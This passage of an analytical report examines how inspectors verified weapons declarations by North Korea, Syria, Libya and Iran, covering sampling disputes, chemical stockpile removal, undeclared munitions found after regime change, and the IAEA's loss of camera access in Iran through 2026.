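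North Korea was due to deliver its declaration by the end of 2007 but did so on 26 June 2008. The declaration covered plutonium but omitted the number of weapons, and a separate confidential paper addressed American concerns about enrichment and nuclear help to Syria. The next day, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television crews. The demolition was visually striking but did relatively little to prevent the reactor's future use. North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013, using river water to cool it.

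The talks broke down over sampling. North Korea had known since 1992 how much a laboratory could learn from a few swabs. The United States now wanted to take pieces of the reactor's graphite core, where neutrons gradually change the impurities. Measuring these changes shows how much plutonium the reactor has made over its whole life, without relying on the operator's records.

North Korea expected the United States to remove it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for the declaration. The United States would not do so until the two governments agreed on how to verify the declaration. North Korea objected that verification belonged to a later phase, and the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had acknowledged in June that her government was moving it to an earlier one. In August North Korea stopped disabling its plants, and in September it had the IAEA remove the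 seals from the reprocessing plant.

The American negotiator Christopher Hill returned from Pyongyang with an agreement, and on 11 October the United States took North Korea off the list. American officials said inspectors would be able to visit declared sites, visit other sites by mutual consent, and use "sampling and forensic activities". Part of this understanding was only oral. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to visits, documents and interviews with technicians, and in December it refused to put sampling in writing.

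Washington had delisted North Korea before it had the sampling terms in writing. It then said that oil shipments would stop until North Korea accepted a written protocol, although Russia denied having agreed to this. Japan had never sent its share of the energy aid because of a dispute over citizens North Korea had abducted. So each side could again point to something the other had not delivered. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, the Security Council condemned the launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear weapon in May.

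On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, into a building at Yongbyon and showed him what they said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The building had been a fuel plant, which IAEA inspectors monitored until 2009. The North Koreans said they had begun installing the equipment in April 2009. Hecker thought this was too quick unless they had already built and tested centrifuges elsewhere. If he was right, North Korea had been building and testing centrifuges at another site while inspectors were monitoring Yongbyon.

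### What eight years without plutonium were worth

The Agreed Framework did stop the plants it covered. The small reactor can make roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it might have made 48 kilograms during the eight-year freeze. That would be enough for six bombs, using the IAEA's estimate of about 8 kilograms for a first bomb. The freeze also kept the plutonium in the 8,000 rods out of weapons until 2003.

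The two larger reactors mattered more. In 2002 the CIA estimated that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs by the same measure. Both decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed them, though it might not have finished them anyway because its economy was collapsing in the 1990s.

However, the inspectors learned nothing about the missing plutonium and could not look for centrifuges. The freeze probably also made enrichment more attractive, because the IAEA was monitoring the plutonium facilities and a centrifuge plant is far easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat. The freeze was still worthwhile, because North Korea obtained its first plutonium weapons years later than it could have, and with the large reactors it might have had many more. But the longer the freeze lasted, the more misleading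 it became to judge the whole programme by the lack of activity at Yongbyon.

### What outsiders can check in 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, which are enough to follow construction. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that North Korea had been extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that the exterior was complete by late October. Satellites can also detect steam and warm water leaving a reactor, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test.

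An enrichment plant is harder to monitor by satellite than a reactor because its roof hides more of the activity. In a report of 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a new two-storey building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. The agency compared satellite images with state media photographs from Kim Jong Un's visit in June that showed centrifuges on both floors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The building could house up to 28 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. The IAEA also saw signs that enrichment had begun in January in an annex at Kangson, near the capital, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

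The photographs are useful evidence, but North Korea chose which rooms to show and when. Without access, outsiders cannot measure how many centrifuges are running, how highly they enrich the uranium or how much of it North Korea has stored. Grossi's figure of "a few dozen warheads", which Vanguard reported from Seoul, is an estimate. North Korea may also have plants that neither satellites nor state photographers have revealed.

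If inspectors returned to North Korea, they could measure the enriched uranium they were shown and take samples from the centrifuges. It would be harder to account for the plutonium that North Korea separated before 1992. The IAEA never verified the original declaration, and in 2003 North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods that might have revealed the plutonium's history.

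## Syria and Libya: chemical weapons declared, removed and found again later

Libya and Syria allow a rare test, not yet possible for North Korea, of whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The governments that declared their chemical weapons later fell and their successors opened the sites, and both declarations turned out to have left weapons out.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitored both countries on behalf of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons.

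### A stockpile leaves a country at war

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed more than 1,000 people, according to UN News (2025). The United States threatened air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Russia, Assad's ally, then negotiated an alternative with the United States, and the two governments published a framework for it on 14 September.

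The US-Russian framework, circulated by the United Nations (2013), gave Syria one week to list its chemical agents, munitions and sites. The two powers wanted the weapons out of the country and destroyed by the middle of 2014. According to the Jerusalem Post's *What is the US-Russian agreement on Syrian chemical weapons?*, the agreement also let inspectors go to any site at once and gave Syria until November to destroy its equipment for making the chemicals and filling munitions. If Syria broke the terms, the Security Council "should impose measures", but Russia could veto them.

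Syria sent in its list on 19 September. Arms Control Today's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* noted that the list met the deadline but reportedly had several gaps. Inspectors began work on 1 October, and five days later Syrian soldiers started cutting up equipment as they watched. By the end of the month, the OPCW could confirm that the declared production and filling equipment no longer worked. Even if the rest of the plan had failed, Syria could not have used that equipment to replace what it gave up.

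The formal declaration followed on 23 October and listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, some 1,230 empty munitions and 23 sites. *Syria's CW declaration*, an article on the specialist blog The Trench, pointed out that the tonnage was a third larger than outsiders had assumed. Syria could exceed that outside estimate and still be hiding something, although the larger total made the declaration look honest.

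The war kept inspectors away from two of the 23 sites that October. At one, near Aleppo, Syrian personnel followed the inspectors' directions and carried sealed cameras that recorded the place and time of each picture. The pictures showed an abandoned, battle-damaged building, as Syria had declared. This was a sensible improvisation for a site that Syria said was empty, but it relied on the inspected party to operate the cameras.

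The OPCW had never worked in a war zone on this scale. Uzumcu (2024), its director-general at the time, recalled that he wanted the OPCW to lead while the UN handled logistics and security, but that the UN also wanted to lead. The two organisations agreed on a joint mission under one coordinator, and more than 30 countries and the European Union paid into a fund for it.

Destroying the chemicals inside Syria would have required a large plant and someone to defend it. Shipping them out required another country to accept them, and Albania, the most likely candidate, refused in November 2013 after street protests. The United States therefore fitted out a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, to destroy the chemicals at sea.

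Syrian trucks carried the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The first load left on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing all the most dangerous chemicals. Syria blamed the fighting for the delays, while American officials accused it of stalling. In the spring, after a shipment of more than 64 tonnes, Russia's foreign ministry said 59% of the chemicals had been removed or destroyed (CBW Events, *Syria Chronology*, 2014). The last load left on 23 June.

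The *Cape Ray* took on about 600 tonnes of chemicals at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro on 2 July. Most of the cargo, 581 tonnes, was DF. Syria's sarin was a binary weapon, so soldiers mixed DF with an ordinary alcohol shortly before use. Destroying the alcohol, which Syria could do at home, had little effect because it is easy to buy more, but DF is difficult to make. The other 20 tonnes or so were sulfur mustard, a ready-to-use blistering agent.

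Crews on the ship used two sealed units to mix the DF with water and the mustard with hot water, which broke both down into much less toxic liquids. They finished on 18 August, and plants in Finland and Germany treated the waste. Other chemicals from Syria went to commercial incinerators in Europe and the United States, which destroyed the last of them in January 2016.

Because the declared stockpile had left Syria, Assad could have expelled every inspector in July 2014 without recovering any of its DF, a sarin precursor. North Korea's spent fuel was still in the country, so the government only had to cut the seals on the storage pond to regain access to it.

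Removing the declared chemicals could not show whether Syria had declared everything. At Latakia, inspectors compared what went onto the ships with Syria's declaration, and the two would have matched even if Syria had hidden more. The ban also let Syria keep chlorine, which water companies use and governments need not declare for such purposes. SIPRI reports that UN and OPCW investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a chlorine attack at Talmenes on 21 April 2014, when the ships were still collecting the declared stockpile.

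### Twenty amendments

In April 2014 the OPCW set up the Declaration Assessment Team, a small group of specialists who interviewed Syrian officials, read their records and took samples. The team had made 15 visits by March 2016, according to the Arms Control Association.

Sulfur mustard was one of the largest problems. Syria had made 385 tonnes of it between 2004 and 2007 but had declared only about 20, according to a *Foreign Policy* article summarised by Daily Alert. Syria said it had destroyed 200 tonnes in March 2013, a few months before it joined the Convention. The Trench's *Syria* noted that the country had at first failed to tell the OPCW about this destruction. Al-bab (2020) reported that Syria also claimed to have used 70 tonnes of mustard and 15 tonnes of nerve agent in research. The inspectors found that hard to believe, because research needs only tiny amounts.

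Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into ordinary ones. Inspectors found traces of chemicals linked to the nerve agents sarin, VX and soman. Some of the traces came from a government research centre near Damascus that Syria had not declared as part of its weapons programme. Arms Control Today's *Syrian Chemical Arms Still Seen as Issue* quoted an American official as saying that Syria had promised to investigate these, but that the promise had produced no results a year later.

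Syria amended its declaration 20 times under Assad. Although repeated corrections can be a sign of good faith, especially when war has affected a country's records and bases, Syria often changed its account after inspectors confronted it with evidence, as Iraq had done, and its new explanations raised more questions. In 2021 a senior UN official told the Security Council that inspectors had found a chemical warfare agent in their samples, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain* (2021). From that spring Syria refused a visa to the inspection team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW would not send the full team without the expert.

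The OPCW has recorded 26 unresolved issues since 2014, of which it has settled seven.

### Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from. That October, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team the Security Council had created to identify who was using chemical weapons, concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

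Syria replied that it had no chemical weapons left, and Assad called the attack a fabrication. Russia first said that a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel chemical store, then argued that somebody had probably set off the sarin on the ground. It objected that the investigators had never visited the town and that the opposition had handled their samples. It also pointed to hospital records showing that dozens of patients arrived before the attack.

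The investigators had stayed away because the town was dangerous, which weakens their finding. But samples from the town supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. Experts who studied the crater thought a bomb dropped from an aircraft had most likely made it. According to Syria's flight records, its aircraft stayed about five kilometres from the town, and a weapons expert advised that a bomb could travel that far if the aircraft was high and fast enough. The investigators could not explain the hospital records, which might have indicated staging or merely poor record-keeping in an emergency, but they judged that this did not outweigh the other evidence.

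The chemical evidence is more persuasive. In 2014 the OPCW kept samples of the DF that Syria handed over, which later gave investigators a way to trace any it had held back. The samples contained unusual impurities from the way Syria made DF, and the sarin from Khan Shaykhun had matching impurities. The investigators thought it very likely that the DF in that sarin came from the original Syrian stockpile. Thieves could in theory have taken some DF before the ships arrived, but the rebels had no air force to drop the sarin, so it is more likely that Syria held some back.

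Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, which ended in November 2017. In June 2018, the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the attackers itself. In 2020 its new team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah, a town south of Khan Shaykhun, in late March 2017. The OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites behind those attacks. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. This was the first time they had suspended a member's rights, but it was a mild penalty for using a nerve agent.

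Russia still argues that the OPCW has no legitimate power to assign blame. In the Security Council debate recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia also accused the organisation's staff of dragging out the dispute over Syria's declaration for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. Inspectors' findings since Assad fell make that accusation hard to defend.

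### What the new government opened

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Within days Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. Its foreign minister said it did so to ensure the weapons would not "fall into the hands of radicals". The strikes may have stopped looters from taking some weapons, but they probably also destroyed evidence of what Assad had kept.

The new government invited inspectors in, and they have been visiting sites since March 2025. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its report of 24 May, Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May its teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. At least four of these locations may be sites that Assad should have declared. Samples from buried,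 decaying barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

Even with a willing host, the inspectors lost track of some material. Syria told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and its army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and returned only after security improved.

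In May they made their most important discovery, at undeclared places on the northern coast and in central Syria. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) gives the Syrian count: 54 aerial bombs, 25 surface-to-surface munitions, materials for making sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. According to the United Nations' *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons*, the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta.

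In June Syria amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, a newly discovered chemical used in making nerve agents, and the empty munitions. It also listed two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, where it was keeping what the teams had found. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. In August its inspectors watched Syrian crews destroy 42 of the empty bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014.

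Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, because armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and Islamic State had used chemical weapons. The last part is true. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed non-state attackers for mustard attacks at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. But Islamic State had no aircraft to drop 54 bombs, and Assad's forces held most of the coast throughout the war. Russia's request for independent checks is more reasonable, since the new government consists largely of Assad's former enemies and its own teams helped find the weapons. The OPCW can compare those teams' finds with laboratory results and with the old government's documents, which would be difficult to forge in such numbers.

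By June 2026 Syria had handed over 60,000 pages and, by its own count, received 32 visits by inspectors to suspected sites, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. By October it had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria was also holding 18 suspects, including senior officers. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

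The issues left over from Assad's declaration have proved harder to resolve, and 19 were still open in September 2026, the same number as in May. Syria's foreign minister said that his predecessors had hidden or destroyed records, and that mines and damaged buildings made some sites difficult to search. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect a completely accurate declaration.

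### Libya's hidden shells

Libya had less to declare than Syria and seemed more willing to declare it. In December 2003, after months of talks with Britain and the United States, its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his secret weapons programmes. Libya joined the Convention early the next year. It declared nearly 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, about 1,390 tonnes of chemicals for making weapons, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks while inspectors watched.

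The mustard agent took much longer to destroy. Libya started only in October 2010 and had destroyed a little over half when a heating unit broke down in February 2011. The uprising against Gaddafi began that month, and the inspectors left.

After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities told the OPCW that he had kept chemical weapons he hadn't declared. In January 2012, inspectors visited Ruwagha, a desert depot that also held the declared mustard. At the Libyans' request, they examined some munitions, mostly artillery shells, and confirmed that these were chemical weapons. The final list included 517 shells and eight bombs filled with mustard. Gaddafi had declared unfilled bombs and mustard stored separately, but no filled munitions.

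It is not clear why Gaddafi kept the shells. He may have wanted a small reserve, or officers may have failed to report them to him. They don't seem to have been used in 2011, although he was fighting for his life. Libya finished destroying all its mustard agent, declared and undeclared, in January 2014, with help from the United States, Canada and Germany.

The remaining 500 tonnes or so of precursor chemicals stayed in the desert until 2016, when Islamic State held territory in Libya and foreign governments worried about theft. That August a Danish ship took them to Germany, where a plant finished destroying them in January 2018. The successor government had declared the hidden shells before the shipment, so outsiders had better reason to think the declared stockpile was complete than they had in Syria.

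### How much the declarations missed

The estimate of how much was hidden is firmer for Libya than for Syria. Libya eventually destroyed about 26.3 tonnes of mustard, and Gaddafi had declared about 24.7, so he had hidden at least about 1.6 tonnes, or 6% of the total. The true share could be higher, because nobody has searched Libya as thoroughly as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq. It is probably not much higher, though, because no large hidden stock has turned up since 2012, despite years of fighting and looting.

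The share of Syria's chemical stockpile missing from its declaration can only be estimated as a range. The highest estimate is 23%, or 380 of 1,680 tonnes. It assumes that in 2013 Syria still had all the mustard it made between 2004 and 2007 but did not declare, about 365 tonnes, as well as the 15 tonnes of nerve agent it said it had used for research. If Syria did destroy 200 tonnes of mustard in March 2013, as it said, the share falls to 12%, or 180 of 1,480 tonnes. The share would be lower still if Syria was also telling the truth about the research, and it could be below 1% if the missing paperwork mostly reflects poor record-keeping.

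The share also depends on what one counts.

| | In the first declaration | Found later | Minimum share missed | If the worst suspicions are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya: mustard | 24.7 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes | 6% | Probably not much higher |
| Libya: munitions | About 3,560, all empty | 525, all filled | 13% | Probably not much higher |
| Syria: chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes | Some sarin materials and traces of agents | Probably under 1% | 23% |
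| Syria: munitions | About 1,230, all empty | 79 | 6% | Over 60% |

The last figure assumes that Syria kept all 2,000 bombs it said it had converted. That seems unlikely, since searches had found only 54 by May 2026, but inspectors had visited only a fraction of the suspected sites. If one in five of the hundred or so suspected sites should have been declared, roughly the proportion among those visited by May, there would be about 20 undeclared sites. The real number could be lower if inspectors went to the most suspicious sites first, or higher because the four undeclared sites they had identified were a minimum.

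The tonnage of a hidden stock is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The bomb at Khan Shaykhun can't have held more than a few hundred kilograms, and 300 kilograms is only about 0.02% of what Syria declared. A declaration that was 99.9% complete could therefore still have left Assad with enough for several such attacks.

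## Iran: camera recordings and inspections under the inspected state's control

The uranium that most worries inspectors in Iran is material that Iran declared, unlike the weapons that inspectors had to look for in Syria. The IAEA had measured almost all of this uranium before June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran and inspections at those sites stopped. By then the agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges, partly because Iran kept the recordings from the agency's cameras.

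### The 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, and stockpile no more than 202.8 kilograms of it. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. In return, Iran would get relief from most nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

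IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes how inspectors followed uranium ore concentrate until it reached the conversion plant. Instruments in the enrichment plants measured the enrichment level continuously, and inspectors could enter the plants at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. They also monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts of a centrifuge.

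Monitoring the workshops was the most unusual of these measures, because ordinary nuclear inspections track uranium and plutonium, and a new centrifuge contains neither. If inspectors had counted every rotor tube made in these workshops, Iran would have needed another, undeclared workshop to make centrifuges for a secret enrichment plant.

The deal also limited how long Iran could keep inspectors out of a place it had not declared. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request for access. A commission of the parties then had seven days to advise on a solution, by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to carry it out. Iran, Russia and China together could not block the other five members, so Iran could delay an inspection for up to 24 days but could not lawfully veto it. Critics thought that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, while defenders replied that traces of uranium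 are very hard to remove. Both were right, since uranium dust gets into floors and drains, but people can remove computers and papers by truck in an hour.

### Iranians take the samples at Parchin

The IAEA had wanted since early 2012 to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, where it suspected Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran refused, and satellite photographs then showed it demolishing structures, scraping away soil and laying asphalt around the building. Under a compromise carried out in September 2015, Iranian staff wiped surfaces inside the building to collect samples while the IAEA monitored them, with no inspector in the room. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, and his deputy visited the building on 20 September and found it empty and recently renovated.

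When the Associated Press reported the plan that August, critics said that Iran would be inspecting itself. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectors, said he could think of no similar concession to any other country. Amano answered that the agency had kept responsibility for the process and could vouch for the samples. His deputy said that other states had also taken samples while the agency watched.

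A host that takes its own samples can cheat by swapping the used cloth for a clean one, or by wiping a wall it has already scrubbed. Close observation and sealed sample bags protect fairly well against a swapped cloth. They don't help if the wall has been scrubbed, but neither does having an inspector take the sample. The laboratories found two particles of what looked like processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The IAEA still rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. It concluded in December 2015 that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. The delay of more than three years probably did much more damage than letting Iran take the samples, although that arrangement set an awkward precedent for other hosts to cite.

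### Both sides stop complying

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal, and his government restored its sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal left out missiles. He also cited an archive of Iran's past weapons research that Israel had just made public.

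Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. It passed the cap on its stock of enriched uranium on 1 July 2019, exceeded the 3.67% limit on enrichment a week later, and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. It argued that two paragraphs of the deal let it stop complying if sanctions returned. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20%. By mid-February it had 2,967.8 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than 14 times the limit. In April it began enriching to 60%, most of the way to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer.

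The United States broke its side of the deal first, while Iran was still keeping to the limits. The paragraphs Iran relied on gave it a respectable case for reducing its commitments, but its response went well beyond what it needed to show displeasure, since very few civilian uses call for uranium enriched to 60%. For almost 20 months after Iran first exceeded a limit, inspectors kept nearly all the access the deal had given them, so other governments knew almost exactly what Iran was doing.

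### Recordings under two seals

That access ended in February 2021. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring the government to stop the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly. Iran told the IAEA it would stop what it called "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February.

Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, flew to Tehran and obtained a compromise two days before the deadline. The IAEA's cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings without showing them to the agency. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if sanctions ended within that time and would otherwise delete them. The compromise was meant to keep the deal alive while the new Biden administration negotiated its return. If the talks succeeded, inspectors could watch the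 recordings to learn what had happened in the meantime.

A joint statement that September, which the IAEA quoted to its board, described how Iran would store the camera recordings. Inspectors would replace each full memory card and leave it in Iran, sealed by both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation. The IAEA could check its seal to see whether Iranians had opened the package and altered the images, and Iran could check its own to see whether the IAEA had looked at them without permission.

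Neither seal could make Iran hand over the package. Iran could withhold the recording without breaking either seal, or burn it and destroy the seals along with the images. If Iran burned it, the IAEA would know that the recording was gone but not what had been on it. Seals deter a host from passing off altered evidence as genuine, but Iran had said openly that it might delete the evidence.

Iran kept the recordings itself and would release them once it received sanctions relief. A duplicate set held by a neutral country would have protected the IAEA against Iran deleting them, but Iran would then have lost much of its bargaining power.

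Iran could also damage the record by doing nothing. On 24 May it agreed to extend the arrangement until 24 June. A week before that date, the IAEA wrote to ask what would happen next, and on 25 June it reported that Iran had not replied. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021), an American research group, the cameras needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months. The next service was due by 24 August, but Iran did not let inspectors do the work until 20 to 22 September. A camera that stopped recording on 24 August would have missed almost four weeks.

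### The workshop at Karaj

Iran's September permission did not cover a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows. An attack had damaged the building on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran then removed the workshop's four IAEA cameras. Bloomberg (2021) reported that when inspectors saw them on 4 September, one had been destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and memory were missing.

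Iran turned away inspectors who went to the workshop on 26 September to install new cameras. It said the September agreement did not cover Karaj, which Grossi denied. Iran also said its security services were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to plan the attack. In its November 2021 report, the IAEA categorically rejected that idea. It said the cameras were an ordinary commercial model and that the agency checked each one on delivery and tracked it from then on.

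Iran offered no evidence for its suspicion, but any government that knew American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera system would have wondered about the IAEA's cameras. In December the IAEA sensibly agreed to let Iranian officials examine a sample camera while inspectors watched, and Iran agreed to let the agency put cameras back in the workshop before the end of the month. But Iran would still withhold the footage, as Gambrell (2021) noted in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*. In January 2022 Iran moved production of these parts to Isfahan.

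Nobody outside Iran has established what happened to the missing memory. AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021) quotes Grossi as saying "We have doubts about that" when asked whether it could have vanished in the attack. Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021) reports that an Iranian official insisted the next day that the attack had destroyed it. Iran gave the IAEA the remains of the camera without even a fragment of the recording unit or the memory card. An explosion can destroy a memory card, but it seems more likely that someone removed both parts, before or after the attack. That person could have been a saboteur, a cleaner or an official trying to conceal something.

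### Twenty-seven cameras

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at three places it had not declared. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. Grossi warned that unless the cameras were reinstalled within three or four weeks, the agency would be unable to reconstruct what had happened. They were not reinstalled by then. The talks on reviving the deal failed that autumn, and Iran never released the recordings.

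Suppose inspectors know that a workshop had made 1,000 centrifuge rotor tubes when its cameras were removed, and that it can make up to 100 a month. After a year without cameras, the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,200. New cameras would show how many tubes the workshop made from then on, but the uncertainty of 1,200 tubes would remain. Iran's cascades for enriching uranium to 60% had up to 164 centrifuges each, so 1,200 tubes would be enough for about seven cascades of that size. The IAEA installed some cameras in workshops at Isfahan in 2023, again without access to the recordings.

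In Iraq, a foreign supplier's delivery records had helped UNSCOM account for missiles that inspectors never saw. Iran, however, made its own centrifuges. Even before the cameras came down, it was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA did not monitor, so inspectors could not set a firm upper limit on the number of centrifuges by counting raw material. They could check Iran's production records, but those would be only another declaration. The agency concluded that it could never restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. It could still count the machines at the enrichment plants, but it could not tell how many others Iran had in storage or in use elsewhere.

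Iran's reaction to the board's criticism in 2022 was part of a pattern. According to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* in Arms Control Today, Iran announced after another critical resolution in November 2024 that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. A board that ignores obstruction encourages more of it, but these resolutions carried hardly any penalty, and Iran used them as grounds for reducing what inspectors could see or raising its output.

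### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The same day Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. A rule that Iran had stopped applying in February 2021 required it to report such a plant as soon as it decided to build one. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning.

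The attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved. Iran has never told the agency what the measures were.

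The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their own safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records the negotiations that followed. In August Iran offered to consider inspections of undamaged plants case by case. For damaged plants, it would first write a report and then negotiate access. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances, though he was willing to adapt the inspections to Iran's security concerns.

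Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites and required Iran to report on the bombed ones. Inspectors returned to some undamaged plants, but Iran never supplied the report. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their right to do so. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

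### The war of 2026 and the referral to the Security Council

In early February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite photographs of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the material there and to visit the new enrichment plant. Iran replied that the plant and the tunnels had been illegally attacked. The agency then offered to examine the plant's design elsewhere, such as at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) does not record Iran accepting this offer.

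The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its work in Iran once more. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on ending the war. Under it, a final agreement would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The following week Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over, and on 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped meeting its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, published this chronology in a Persian version of the agency's November report.

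On 9 September the board voted, over Russian and Chinese objections, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Grossi told the Council on 27 October that revisiting the Cairo agreement might solve some of the practical problems. A week later, Iran wrote to the agency that Trump's open threats of further attacks had removed the conditions for normal inspections.

The agency said in its report of 13 November that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, inspectors had never entered it and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr.

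Iran and the IAEA had still not agreed on access by the beginning of December. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand to inspect the bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them. He added that Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

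### The last estimate

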